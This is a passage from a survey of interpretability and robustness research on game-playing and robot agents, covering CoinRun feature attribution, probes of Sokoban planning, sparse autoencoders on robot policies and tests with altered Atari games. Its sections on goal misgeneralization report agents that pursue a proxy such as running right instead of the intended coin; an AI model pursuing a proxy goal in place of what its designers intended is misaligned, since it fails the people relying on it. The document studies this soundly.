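The readable agents in the previous section needed named objects as input. An ordinary pixel agent isn't given these, but its network may form something similar during training. Afterwards, researchers can search the hidden layers for quantities that respond to something a person can name. They then change those quantities and check whether the agent behaves as they would expect if the name is right.

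### Finding objects inside a CoinRun network

In 2020, a team at OpenAI took apart a trained network that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from scratch, so an agent can't complete every level by memorizing one route.

The team trained the network with PPO for about 2 billion steps on colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. The network has no memory and receives one image at a time, so the game draws the character's speed in a corner of the screen as two grey squares. Besides choosing actions, the network estimates a value, which here is roughly the probability of finishing the level. The trained network failed on about one level in 200.

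The team had also made the network easier to study by using five convolution layers instead of twelve. This concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, which has 32 *channels*, each a map of where one filter responds. To find out which responses matter, the researchers used *attribution*, which divides the network's value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. If aᵢ is one activation and V is the value, then

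attributionᵢ = aᵢ × average of ∂V/∂aᵢ

where the average runs over all the steps as the whole layer grows from zero to its actual activations. Suppose an activation raises the value by 0.1 per unit until it reaches 1 and has no further effect, and that it now stands at 2. Its gradient is 0, so a simple gradient map would give it no credit. Along the path from 0 to 2, however, the gradient is 0.1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages 0.05. The attribution is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, exactly what the activation added. The attributions of the whole layer sum to the difference between the actual value and the value with every activation at zero. Unlike the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, which square every change, attributions keep their sign, so a coin can count for the agent and a buzzsaw against it.

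This still leaves 32 numbers for every location on the screen. The team reduced them with *non-negative matrix factorization*. They took a few thousand screens and made a large table A, with a row for every location on every screen and a column for every channel. The method looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is close to A:

A ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a pattern across the channels, and W gives the amount of each pattern at each location. For example, if two channels contribute 0.2 and 0.1 at one coin and 0.4 and 0.2 at another, a single pattern (2, 1) describes both, in amounts of 0.1 and 0.2. Patterns can't cancel each other out because W and H have no negative entries, so they tend to correspond to separate things. Attributions can be negative, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

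The researchers named each pattern by looking at the parts of real screens where it was strongest. When they used four patterns, they found one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the agent or an enemy moving right. Most patterns were close to a single channel.

### What the patterns explained

The researchers could now replay a game with each pattern in its own colour and look for the causes of mistakes. In one failure, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The network has no memory, so during that time it had no information about the buzzsaw, and the agent steered so far right that it could not avoid the buzzsaw afterwards.

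The team also searched for moments when the value estimate was unusually far from what followed. In one game, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall activated the coin pattern. They called this a hallucination. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw pattern. Both errors were too brief to affect play.

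Some attributions had the wrong sign. A buzzsaw could count in the agent's favour at one location and against it at the next. The team's best guess is that this comes from correlated features, like those that made the weights of the linear Pong agents hard to read. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, for example, so the network can add too much for the coin and subtract the excess for the wall. (The coin's fixed place also explains how agents can learn to run past a coin that someone has moved.)

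### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A name such as "buzzsaw pattern" makes a prediction: an agent without the pattern should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. To test this, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the pattern. If v is the pattern's direction among the 32 channels, they multiplied those weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Since v was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as cutting that channel's connections. They made a second edit for enemies moving left and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

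| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and didn't measurably affect anything else. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps partly because enemies can turn around. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then produced it.

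In the last row, the game did not draw buzzsaws, and the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edit caused only about 39% as large an increase in buzzsaw failures, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. The team repeated the edit but could not raise this figure above about 50% without damaging other abilities.

### The diversity hypothesis

Readable patterns appeared mainly in the third layer. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorized arrangements of colours, and later ones hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. The third layer detects objects and their positions, which CoinRun varies from level to level. The objects' appearance and the rules of the game hardly change.

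This led the team to propose that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level (the *diversity hypothesis*). An agent trained on only a few game levels can use any background detail that happens to mark a place in them. If the game levels keep changing, only features that work everywhere are useful, such as a coin detector, and these are more likely to match something a person would name. The "if" part is looser, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

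To test the hypothesis, the team varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two networks for each. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight main features were readable, based on whether a feature consistently marked the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the two networks' average success rate and the average of the four ratings, one from each researcher for each network.

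| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged readable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 100% | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

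All the networks did almost perfectly on the levels they had trained on, so these differences did not show in their training scores. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven" and pointed out flaws in the experiment. The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features readable and the other found 8.75%. The raters didn't know the number of training levels, but they could partly guess it from how smoothly the value rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it.

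The trend also isn't entirely regular. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 points, but the share of readable features did not increase. So even if varied training produces both general skill and readable features, one can improve without the other.

Later work has tested the hypothesis only indirectly. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, trained agents on CoinRun and three similar games with generated levels. Their networks grouped scenes by what was happening, even when the pictures looked different. Fifteen people watched clips from three of the games and rated three statements about how understandable the groups were. Seven of the nine average ratings were above 4 out of 5. But the researchers had added a module that trains the network to form groups, and in CoinRun,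 a map of an ordinary PPO network's features showed no clear clusters. The researchers also didn't vary the number of levels.

Other results suggest that varied data are not enough. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun. The networks had low test error, but they did not adequately represent the relevant objects and made bad predictions on unusual screens. In image recognition, people asked to judge what single units respond to have not found the units easier to interpret in networks trained on larger datasets. However, a larger dataset isn't necessarily more varied in the way that matters.

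If the hypothesis is right, many Atari games are a bad place to look for readable features. Every game of Pong takes place on the same court, and Breakout always starts with the same wall.

### Why generated images did not help

*Feature visualization* is a method for finding what a unit responds to without searching through real screens. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's activation. For networks that classify photographs, this often produces recognizable textures or parts of objects. For the CoinRun network, it produced shapeless clouds of colour in every layer after the first.

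The OpenAI team tried shifting the image slightly between steps, penalizing extreme colours and retraining the network with noise or randomly generated pictures of the objects. None of this noticeably helped. They think the game doesn't require much vision. A small arrangement of coloured pixels is enough to distinguish a coin from everything else in CoinRun, so that may be all the network detects. Such a detector works on real screens, but the program can make images that could never occur in the game, and the detector responds to those unpredictably.

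The same happened when Filan looked for images that the reward-predicting networks assigned a high reward. On one screen, with the character and the coin moved to the left, the predicted reward was 9.8. Eight steps of optimization raised it to 25 and produced a fuzzy ball around the character and the coin. After 128 steps it was 1,217, and random-looking pixels covered nearly the whole picture. The images therefore showed a weakness in the network, but not how it normally recognizes a reward.

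The CoinRun team used patches of real screens instead. These are easier to recognize, but as with saliency maps, a person still has to guess what in the patch causes the response.

### Reading chosen quantities with probes

Instead of asking what a unit responds to, a researcher can choose a quantity, such as the height of the ball, and test whether the network's activity contains it. A *probe* is a small model trained to make this prediction. The researcher records the activations h on many screens, labels each screen with the true answer and fits a score for every possible answer k:

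scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. Only the probe's weights change during its training, while the network stays fixed. Probes are usually linear because a more powerful probe could compute the answer itself from activations that don't represent it in any simple form.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a test of this kind for 22 Atari games. They used programmers' notes on the games' code to find 308 quantities in the console's memory, such as positions, scores and remaining lives. They trained probes on 35,000 frames and tested them on 10,000 others. The table gives the average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

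| Quantity | Most common answer | Untrained network | Best self-supervised network | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Average over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

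*Self-supervised* means the network learned from the screens alone, without labels or rewards. The best such network learned to recognize which screens and patches of screen directly followed each other. A simple weighted sum of its outputs could still recover much of the game's state. Small objects were the hardest to recover, as they are for methods that learn by reconstructing the whole picture.

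The untrained network still averaged 0.44. Its random filters scramble the picture but don't erase everything in it, so a probe can find the score or a large object that the network never learned to represent. A good probe result therefore means little until one compares it with results from an untrained network or the raw input.

Training can also lead a network to encode a convenient cue and neglect other features. The game Boxing displays a clock, which is enough to tell which screens are consecutive. In Anand and colleagues' comparison, probes recovered the clock from one self-supervised method's representations with an F1 score of 0.79, but the opponent's height on the screen with a score of only 0.04. None of these networks learned from reward, so the scores don't show what a network like DQN represents.

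A probe also can't show that the agent uses what the probe reads. Suppose one hidden unit of a Pong network holds the score, and the weights from that unit to every action are zero. A probe would read the score perfectly, but the score would have no effect on the agent's play. To find out whether a quantity matters, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the agent acts differently.

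### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The most thorough experiments of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires thinking ahead. The network in these experiments learned from reward alone, without a separate model of the game to plan with. It has three convolutional layers with memory, which it runs three times before each move.

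The network's input has one cell per square of the board. In one version, seven numbers describe what is on each square, and in another, each square is a single coloured pixel. Unlike an Atari or CoinRun agent, the network never had to find objects among thousands of pixels, so these studies are about how a network uses objects, not how it finds them. The hidden layers keep the same grid, so researchers know which activations belong to which square.

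Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square but did far better than a probe given the input itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

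They then designed levels with a short and a long route to finish, in which the agent normally took the short one. To make it take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its weights for a direction to the activations at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then finished by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
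|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes evidently found something the network uses to choose its moves. The random edits did surprisingly well in some cases, so such a comparison is necessary.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. If p is the probe's weights for a direction, the reading for that direction is p · h. They raised it to a chosen level α with the smallest possible change to the activations:

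h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

If the reading is 4 and α is 30, the edit raises it to 30. A reading already above 30 stays the same. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if the researchers could produce at least one of the possible alternatives.

| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1, %) | Average effect | Best case |
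|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The second and third probes predicted the future fairly well, but editing the activations they used rarely changed what the agent did. The network may still use these quantities, because the researchers edited only one square, and the activations on other squares still represented the old route. Bush and colleagues had edited several squares in simpler levels, which may be why their edits to the agent's route worked much better.

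### Reading the algorithm from the weights

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the network without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found many had a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

The filters between these channels build the routes. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 5 of the same row. The box causes the first filters to activate "box right" at column 2, and the target causes them to activate it at column 4. Other filters copy each activation to the next or previous square, so column 3 becomes active and the two ends meet. A wall in column 3 would produce a negative activation there, which would spread back along the route and suppress it. When two routes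 compete, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains. The 2024 study had used probes and found no sign that the network compares several plans at once, but reading the weights revealed this competition.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by erasing the information the channels carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 route channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the agent-movement channels directly succeeded in 53.2% of cases, while edits based on the corresponding probe succeeded in at most 20.7%. They explain that the probes had given weight both to channels that cause a move and to others that merely accompany it.

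The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards its long routes faded before they were complete. Using their explanation of how it worked, the researchers multiplied the weights of the route-extending filters by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They also had to replace its final layers, which only accept the original board size. Predicting the effect of such a change is more convincing evidence for an explanation than fitting past games.

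Even this account leaves 21 of the 96 channels without a clear meaning, although the network has only 1.29 million parameters and its input already separates the objects. Large networks are far harder to explain. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The company's interpretability team therefore shifted its focus from that goal to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

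### Sparse autoencoders on robots with cameras

Researchers who study large networks often look for a list of readable features instead of a complete algorithm. In 2026, several groups did this with robot policies that move an arm based on camera images and a written instruction. These policies learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but they also have to form their own features from pixels.

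Single units are hard to read in such networks partly because of *superposition*: a layer represents more quantities than it has units, so each unit takes part in several. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions uᵢ and describes each set of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here b is a constant, and each amount αᵢ is zero or positive. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, train it to minimize

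‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many directions or large amounts. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), the constant is zero, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, in amounts of 3 and 4, reproduce the activations exactly with a penalty of 7λ. The third direction alone, in an amount of 5, also reproduces them exactly but with a penalty of 5λ, so training moves toward using it. If the two units are active in this proportion whenever the gripper is about to close, the third direction is a good candidate for a "gripper closing" feature.

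People usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active, which can be misleading. Ahmed and colleagues instead listed possible names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active in runs that weren't used to choose the name. Some names passed this test in every policy they studied. Swann and colleagues had earlier concluded that most features in such policies were memorized, meaning active in only a few scenes, and had classed at most one in ten as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the different findings to method, because the earlier autoencoder received one average for each camera frame, while theirs processed each part of the image and instruction separately.

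To test whether the features affect movement, researchers held one at a high level while the policy controlled a simulated robot. For 12 of 14 movements in a policy called OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the direction the feature was named for in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In another policy, π0.5, the name of a feature for movement in one direction correctly described when it was active, but holding it high reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6%.

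The features were more useful for detecting failures than for explaining them. In simulation, a monitor that used only named features caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95% and raised a false alarm in 6%. But when a language model diagnosed failures from the feature record, it identified the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On a physical robot, neither monitor's main version was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

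An autoencoder can reproduce a policy's activations almost perfectly and still omit something the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations at one layer of OpenVLA. When they ran the robot on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its success rate fell from 68% to 0. The missing 0.1% shifted the chosen movements slightly, and these errors accumulated until the arm typically stopped moving. The same substitution hardly affected π0.5.

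The researchers edited a feature by keeping the original activations and adding only the change due to that feature. They selected features whose activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp or a release. Switching off one of these at a time reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 48.8% on average, while switching off randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, switching off one selected feature usually stopped the robot from succeeding at all. This shows that the feature matters but gives little evidence of what it represents.

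Gentler edits were more informative. Multiplying one feature of π0.5 by 1.5 made the simulated robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and the robot still completed the task in all 30 trials. The researchers had picked that feature at random, not with their selection method. On a physical robot told to approach either red or yellow chips, scaling a feature changed how close the arm came to the chips of the requested colour, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour it approached. They acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

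## Does what an agent learned hold when the game changes?

Researchers can also test an agent without looking inside its network. They train it on one version of a game, stop the training, and let it play a slightly different version.

A score from the original game can't replace this test, because it depends only on what the agent does in situations that occur in that game. Suppose every level has its prize at the right-hand end. An agent that heads for the prize and an agent that just runs right take the same actions and get the same score, however many levels they play. They will act differently only in a level with the prize somewhere else.

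It also matters whether the change makes the game harder or easier. If the cars in Freeway speed up, even a player who is good at avoiding cars will probably score less, so a lower score doesn't show that an agent learned the wrong thing. If the cars stop, a player who crosses by avoiding cars should score at least as much as before. If an agent scores less in this easier game, either it was following some other rule or it no longer recognizes what is on the screen.

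### The Frostbite argument

In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a block to an igloo, and once the igloo has 15 blocks, the player can enter it and finish the level. The 2015 DQN scored only 328 points after 38 days of play. Its human-normalized score was about 0.06, on a scale where 0 is random play (65 points) and 1 is the human score (4,335 points).

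Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues made Frostbite a central example in their 2017 article *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. DQN had practised almost 500 times as long as the professional tester, and its successors came close to the tester's score only after similarly long training. Lake and colleagues were more interested in how a person who has learned the game can immediately try for other goals, such as getting the lowest possible score, catching as many fish as possible, or touching every floe exactly once. DQN's values estimate future points, so it would need new training for each of these goals. Lake and colleagues concluded that people learn a model of how the game works and use it to plan for whatever goal they have.

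In a reply published alongside the article, Steven Hansen, James McClelland and colleagues objected that people come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, falling and cold water, while DQN starts from random numbers. A network might acquire similar knowledge from many earlier tasks, without anyone building it in. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind, in another reply, agreed that agents need models of the world, but wanted them to learn those models with as little human design as possible. Lake and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that a learner needs such knowledge early, and had taken no position on whether it is innate or learned.

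The two sides disagreed mostly about how to build better agents. Both accepted that DQN lacked something people have, and making small changes to a game is an easy way to find out how much this matters.

### Atari's built-in game modes

Many Atari cartridges offered several modes and difficulty levels. Their designers created these variations to entertain people, not to make a learning algorithm look good or bad. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games and then ran it on other modes. For comparison, they trained new networks for 50 million frames on each of those modes.

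| Game and mode | Default mode | New mode | Trained on the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 |

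In the second row, repeating a single action scores 5.0, so the trained agent did worse than a policy that ignores the screen. The last column shows that this mode is also hard to learn from scratch. The first and fifth rows are stronger evidence about whether learning transfers, because a network trained on those modes scored about as much as on the default game.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. In the two modes with more and faster vehicles, its score rose and then fell, even though it was still improving at the default game. The later training apparently fitted the policy to details of the default game.

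*Regularization*, a standard remedy for this kind of overfitting, discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Farebrother and colleagues added a penalty for large weights, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to DQN's loss and switched off a random 5% to 10% of the units in most layers at each training step. This raised the score from 259 to 456 with moving shields and from 0.2 to 5.8 in fast Freeway, but lowered it from 43 to 31 with hidden bricks. In most modes, the agent still did worse than one trained in that mode.

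The regularized networks were more useful as a starting point. After another 50 million frames of training on fast Freeway, one scored 25.4, while a network trained there from scratch for 100 million frames scored 7.5. So a network can contain features that help in a new version of a game even when its policy scores almost nothing there. In Freeway, though, part of the benefit may come from a tendency to move up, which earns the agent its first points sooner.

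### Running past the coin

Changing the game can also reveal what an agent does instead of the intended task. Researchers built CoinRun to test whether agents can handle new levels. But as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents from pixels on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In training, a policy that was good at reaching the end also did well on the reward the designers intended, but in the new levels it did badly on that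 reward. An agent that falls into the lava has a different problem, because it has lost its skill.

An agent of this kind may not have a goal at all. To test this, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable its path through a level would be if it were maximizing some reward and if it were following an arbitrary fixed policy. They count the behaviour as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the first assumption. They could do this calculation only in a small grid world. In CoinRun, they ran further experiments to check whether the agent was moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end, and the results favoured moving right. The part of the network that estimates value had learned a different cue from the part that chooses actions, so the agent may not have a single goal.

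A success rate alone can hide all this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random among moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the whole difference, so its success rate doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek coins.

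Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The method explores some of the new levels without receiving any reward and produces two candidate rewards that both fit the 100,000 training levels. Those levels can't show which reward is right, so a person looks at a picture for each and chooses. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

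Varying the coin's position in training also works. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. These results also qualify the diversity hypothesis, since thousands of different levels don't help with a feature that is the same in all of them.

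How much variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then varied its position within larger and larger areas around that corner. The agent kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice was a mistake given its training, because "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" had always earned the same reward.

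### Making Atari games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of easier tests to Atari on a large scale. Its tool, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game is running. To create the lazy opponent in Pong, HackAtari reads the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the speed is positive, meaning the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari writes the opponent's previous height back into memory, which keeps the opponent still. The game itself draws the new screen from the changed memory, so nothing looks out of place.

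HackAtari has more than 224 such changes for 33 games. In Freeway, it can stop all the cars. In Frostbite, it can line up the ice floes and hold them still, so the player only has to jump straight up and down. In Kangaroo, it can remove the monkeys and coconuts, which leaves a clear path to the joey. Other changes affect only appearance, such as the colour of the player's boxer.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had learned from pixels for 200 million frames: DQN, three of its descendants, PPO, and IMPALA. IMPALA learns from many copies of a game at once and has a more complex network. They compared the agents with people on 15 games, making one change to each game. The table shows some of the scores before and after the change.

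| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, still floes | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
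| Boxing, red player | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

A newer version of DQN now scores above the professional tester's 4,335 on Frostbite, so Lake and colleagues' complaint about the low score is out of date. Their complaint about flexibility still holds, because DQN lost almost all of its score when the ice floes stood still.

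Some changes also alter how many points are available, so Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play in each version:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

In Freeway, random play scores 0 normally and about 0.5 with stopped cars. When the cars are stopped, people's performance changes by (35.3 − 17.7) / 17.7, or about +99%, and PPO's changes by (7.0 − 31) / 31, or about −77%. A change of −100% means that the agent is no better than random play.

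By this measure, people improved in 13 of the 15 games, and improved a lot in 11. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA held up best of the pixel agents but still lost more than half its score in 10 games. Its average over a wider set of changes stayed above the human reference. Blüml and colleagues suspect that its training method helps, but its network is different too, so the comparison can't show which is responsible.

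### How fair is the comparison with people?

The participants were ordinary players recruited online, not professional testers. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original version for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, then played the changed version for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus up to £3 for high scores. The paper reports 128 participants in its description of the experiment but 134 in its results. Its appendix states that 160 people finished and that the analysis kept 128, but does not explain the figure of 134. With fewer than ten people in a typical game, the averages are imprecise. The 95% interval for Frostbite runs from 167 to 2,834 before the change and from 1,369 to 15,306 after it.

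People also had some advantages. They always played the changed game last, when they had practised more. This could explain small gains like those in Breakout and Space Invaders, but hardly a fivefold gain in Frostbite. They read a description of the game's objective, and the sample instructions for Freeway also stated that the cars would be stopped. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents could not. But fifteen minutes is only 54,000 frames, and DQN needed millions of frames to adjust to a new mode in Farebrother and colleagues' experiments.

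None of this excuses the agents' poor scores, because an agent that crosses a busy road 27 times should be able to cross without instructions when the traffic has stopped.

### Agents that receive objects

An agent that receives a list of objects or a simplified picture of them is much less sensitive to how they are drawn. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO, and found that colour changes had very little effect on them. SCoBots, whose decision trees use named relations between objects, had the smallest overall loss in the study, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Their use of distances between objects may have helped, since relative positions also made Derstroff and colleagues' agents more robust.

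All the object-based agents, including SCoBots, performed much worse under most changes to the gameplay itself. If an agent has only learned what to do when cars are moving, knowing where they are doesn't help it when they stop. Some of these agents also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so small differences between them and the pixel agents mean little.

### What a lower score can mean

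Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts and chose the right actions for the wrong reasons. Good evidence supports this for the lazy opponent in Pong, because a readable agent's decision tree had already shown the same shortcut. For many of the other changes, there is more than one possible explanation for the score.

An agent can learn the right rule and still fail because it can't detect the object the rule depends on. Suppose a Pong agent moves up whenever the ball is above its paddle. If its network finds the ball by brightness and someone recolours the ball, the network may not detect it, and the agent will miss every shot. Its score will fall as far as that of an agent that had learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball. This could explain why scores fell in Boxing and Breakout after a change of colour. In the results with objects, agents that don't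 depend on colour kept their scores, which supports this explanation.

The objects can also look normal but be arranged in a new way. Blüml and colleagues stopped the cars in Freeway, either leaving them at the edge of the screen, so that the road was clear, or moving some to fixed positions. PPO scored 39 with the clear road and 8 with the other arrangement, while IMPALA scored 11 and 35. If either agent had a single wrong rule about moving cars, it would probably fail both times. More likely, each network responds unpredictably to scenes it never saw in training, and some of those responses happen to work.

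In other games the agent may have learned the right rule for the reward it received, so its failure reflects the scoring as much as its understanding of the game. Kangaroo agents that stay on the ground floor to punch monkeys, for example, are doing what their training rewarded, and they have no way left to score once the monkeys are gone. The same may be true of Seaquest, where shooting enemies is the easiest way to score. People did better without the enemies partly because someone had told them what the game was about.

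Further experiments could distinguish some of these cases. If the agent fails because a colour changed, retraining only the first layers of the network should quickly restore the score. If the agent was following the wrong object, moving only that object should make the agent move too. Researchers can use the drop in score to decide where such experiments are worth the effort.

### Rebuilding the games in JAXtari

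HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory, and usually it can do little more than remove something or hold it still. It can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for instance, because their positions aren't in memory. JAXtari doesn't have this limit, because Delfosse and colleagues rewrote the rules of its games as ordinary program code. A researcher can move the ladders, replace coconuts with fireballs, turn a bonus into a hazard or take away points for punching, often in a few lines of code.

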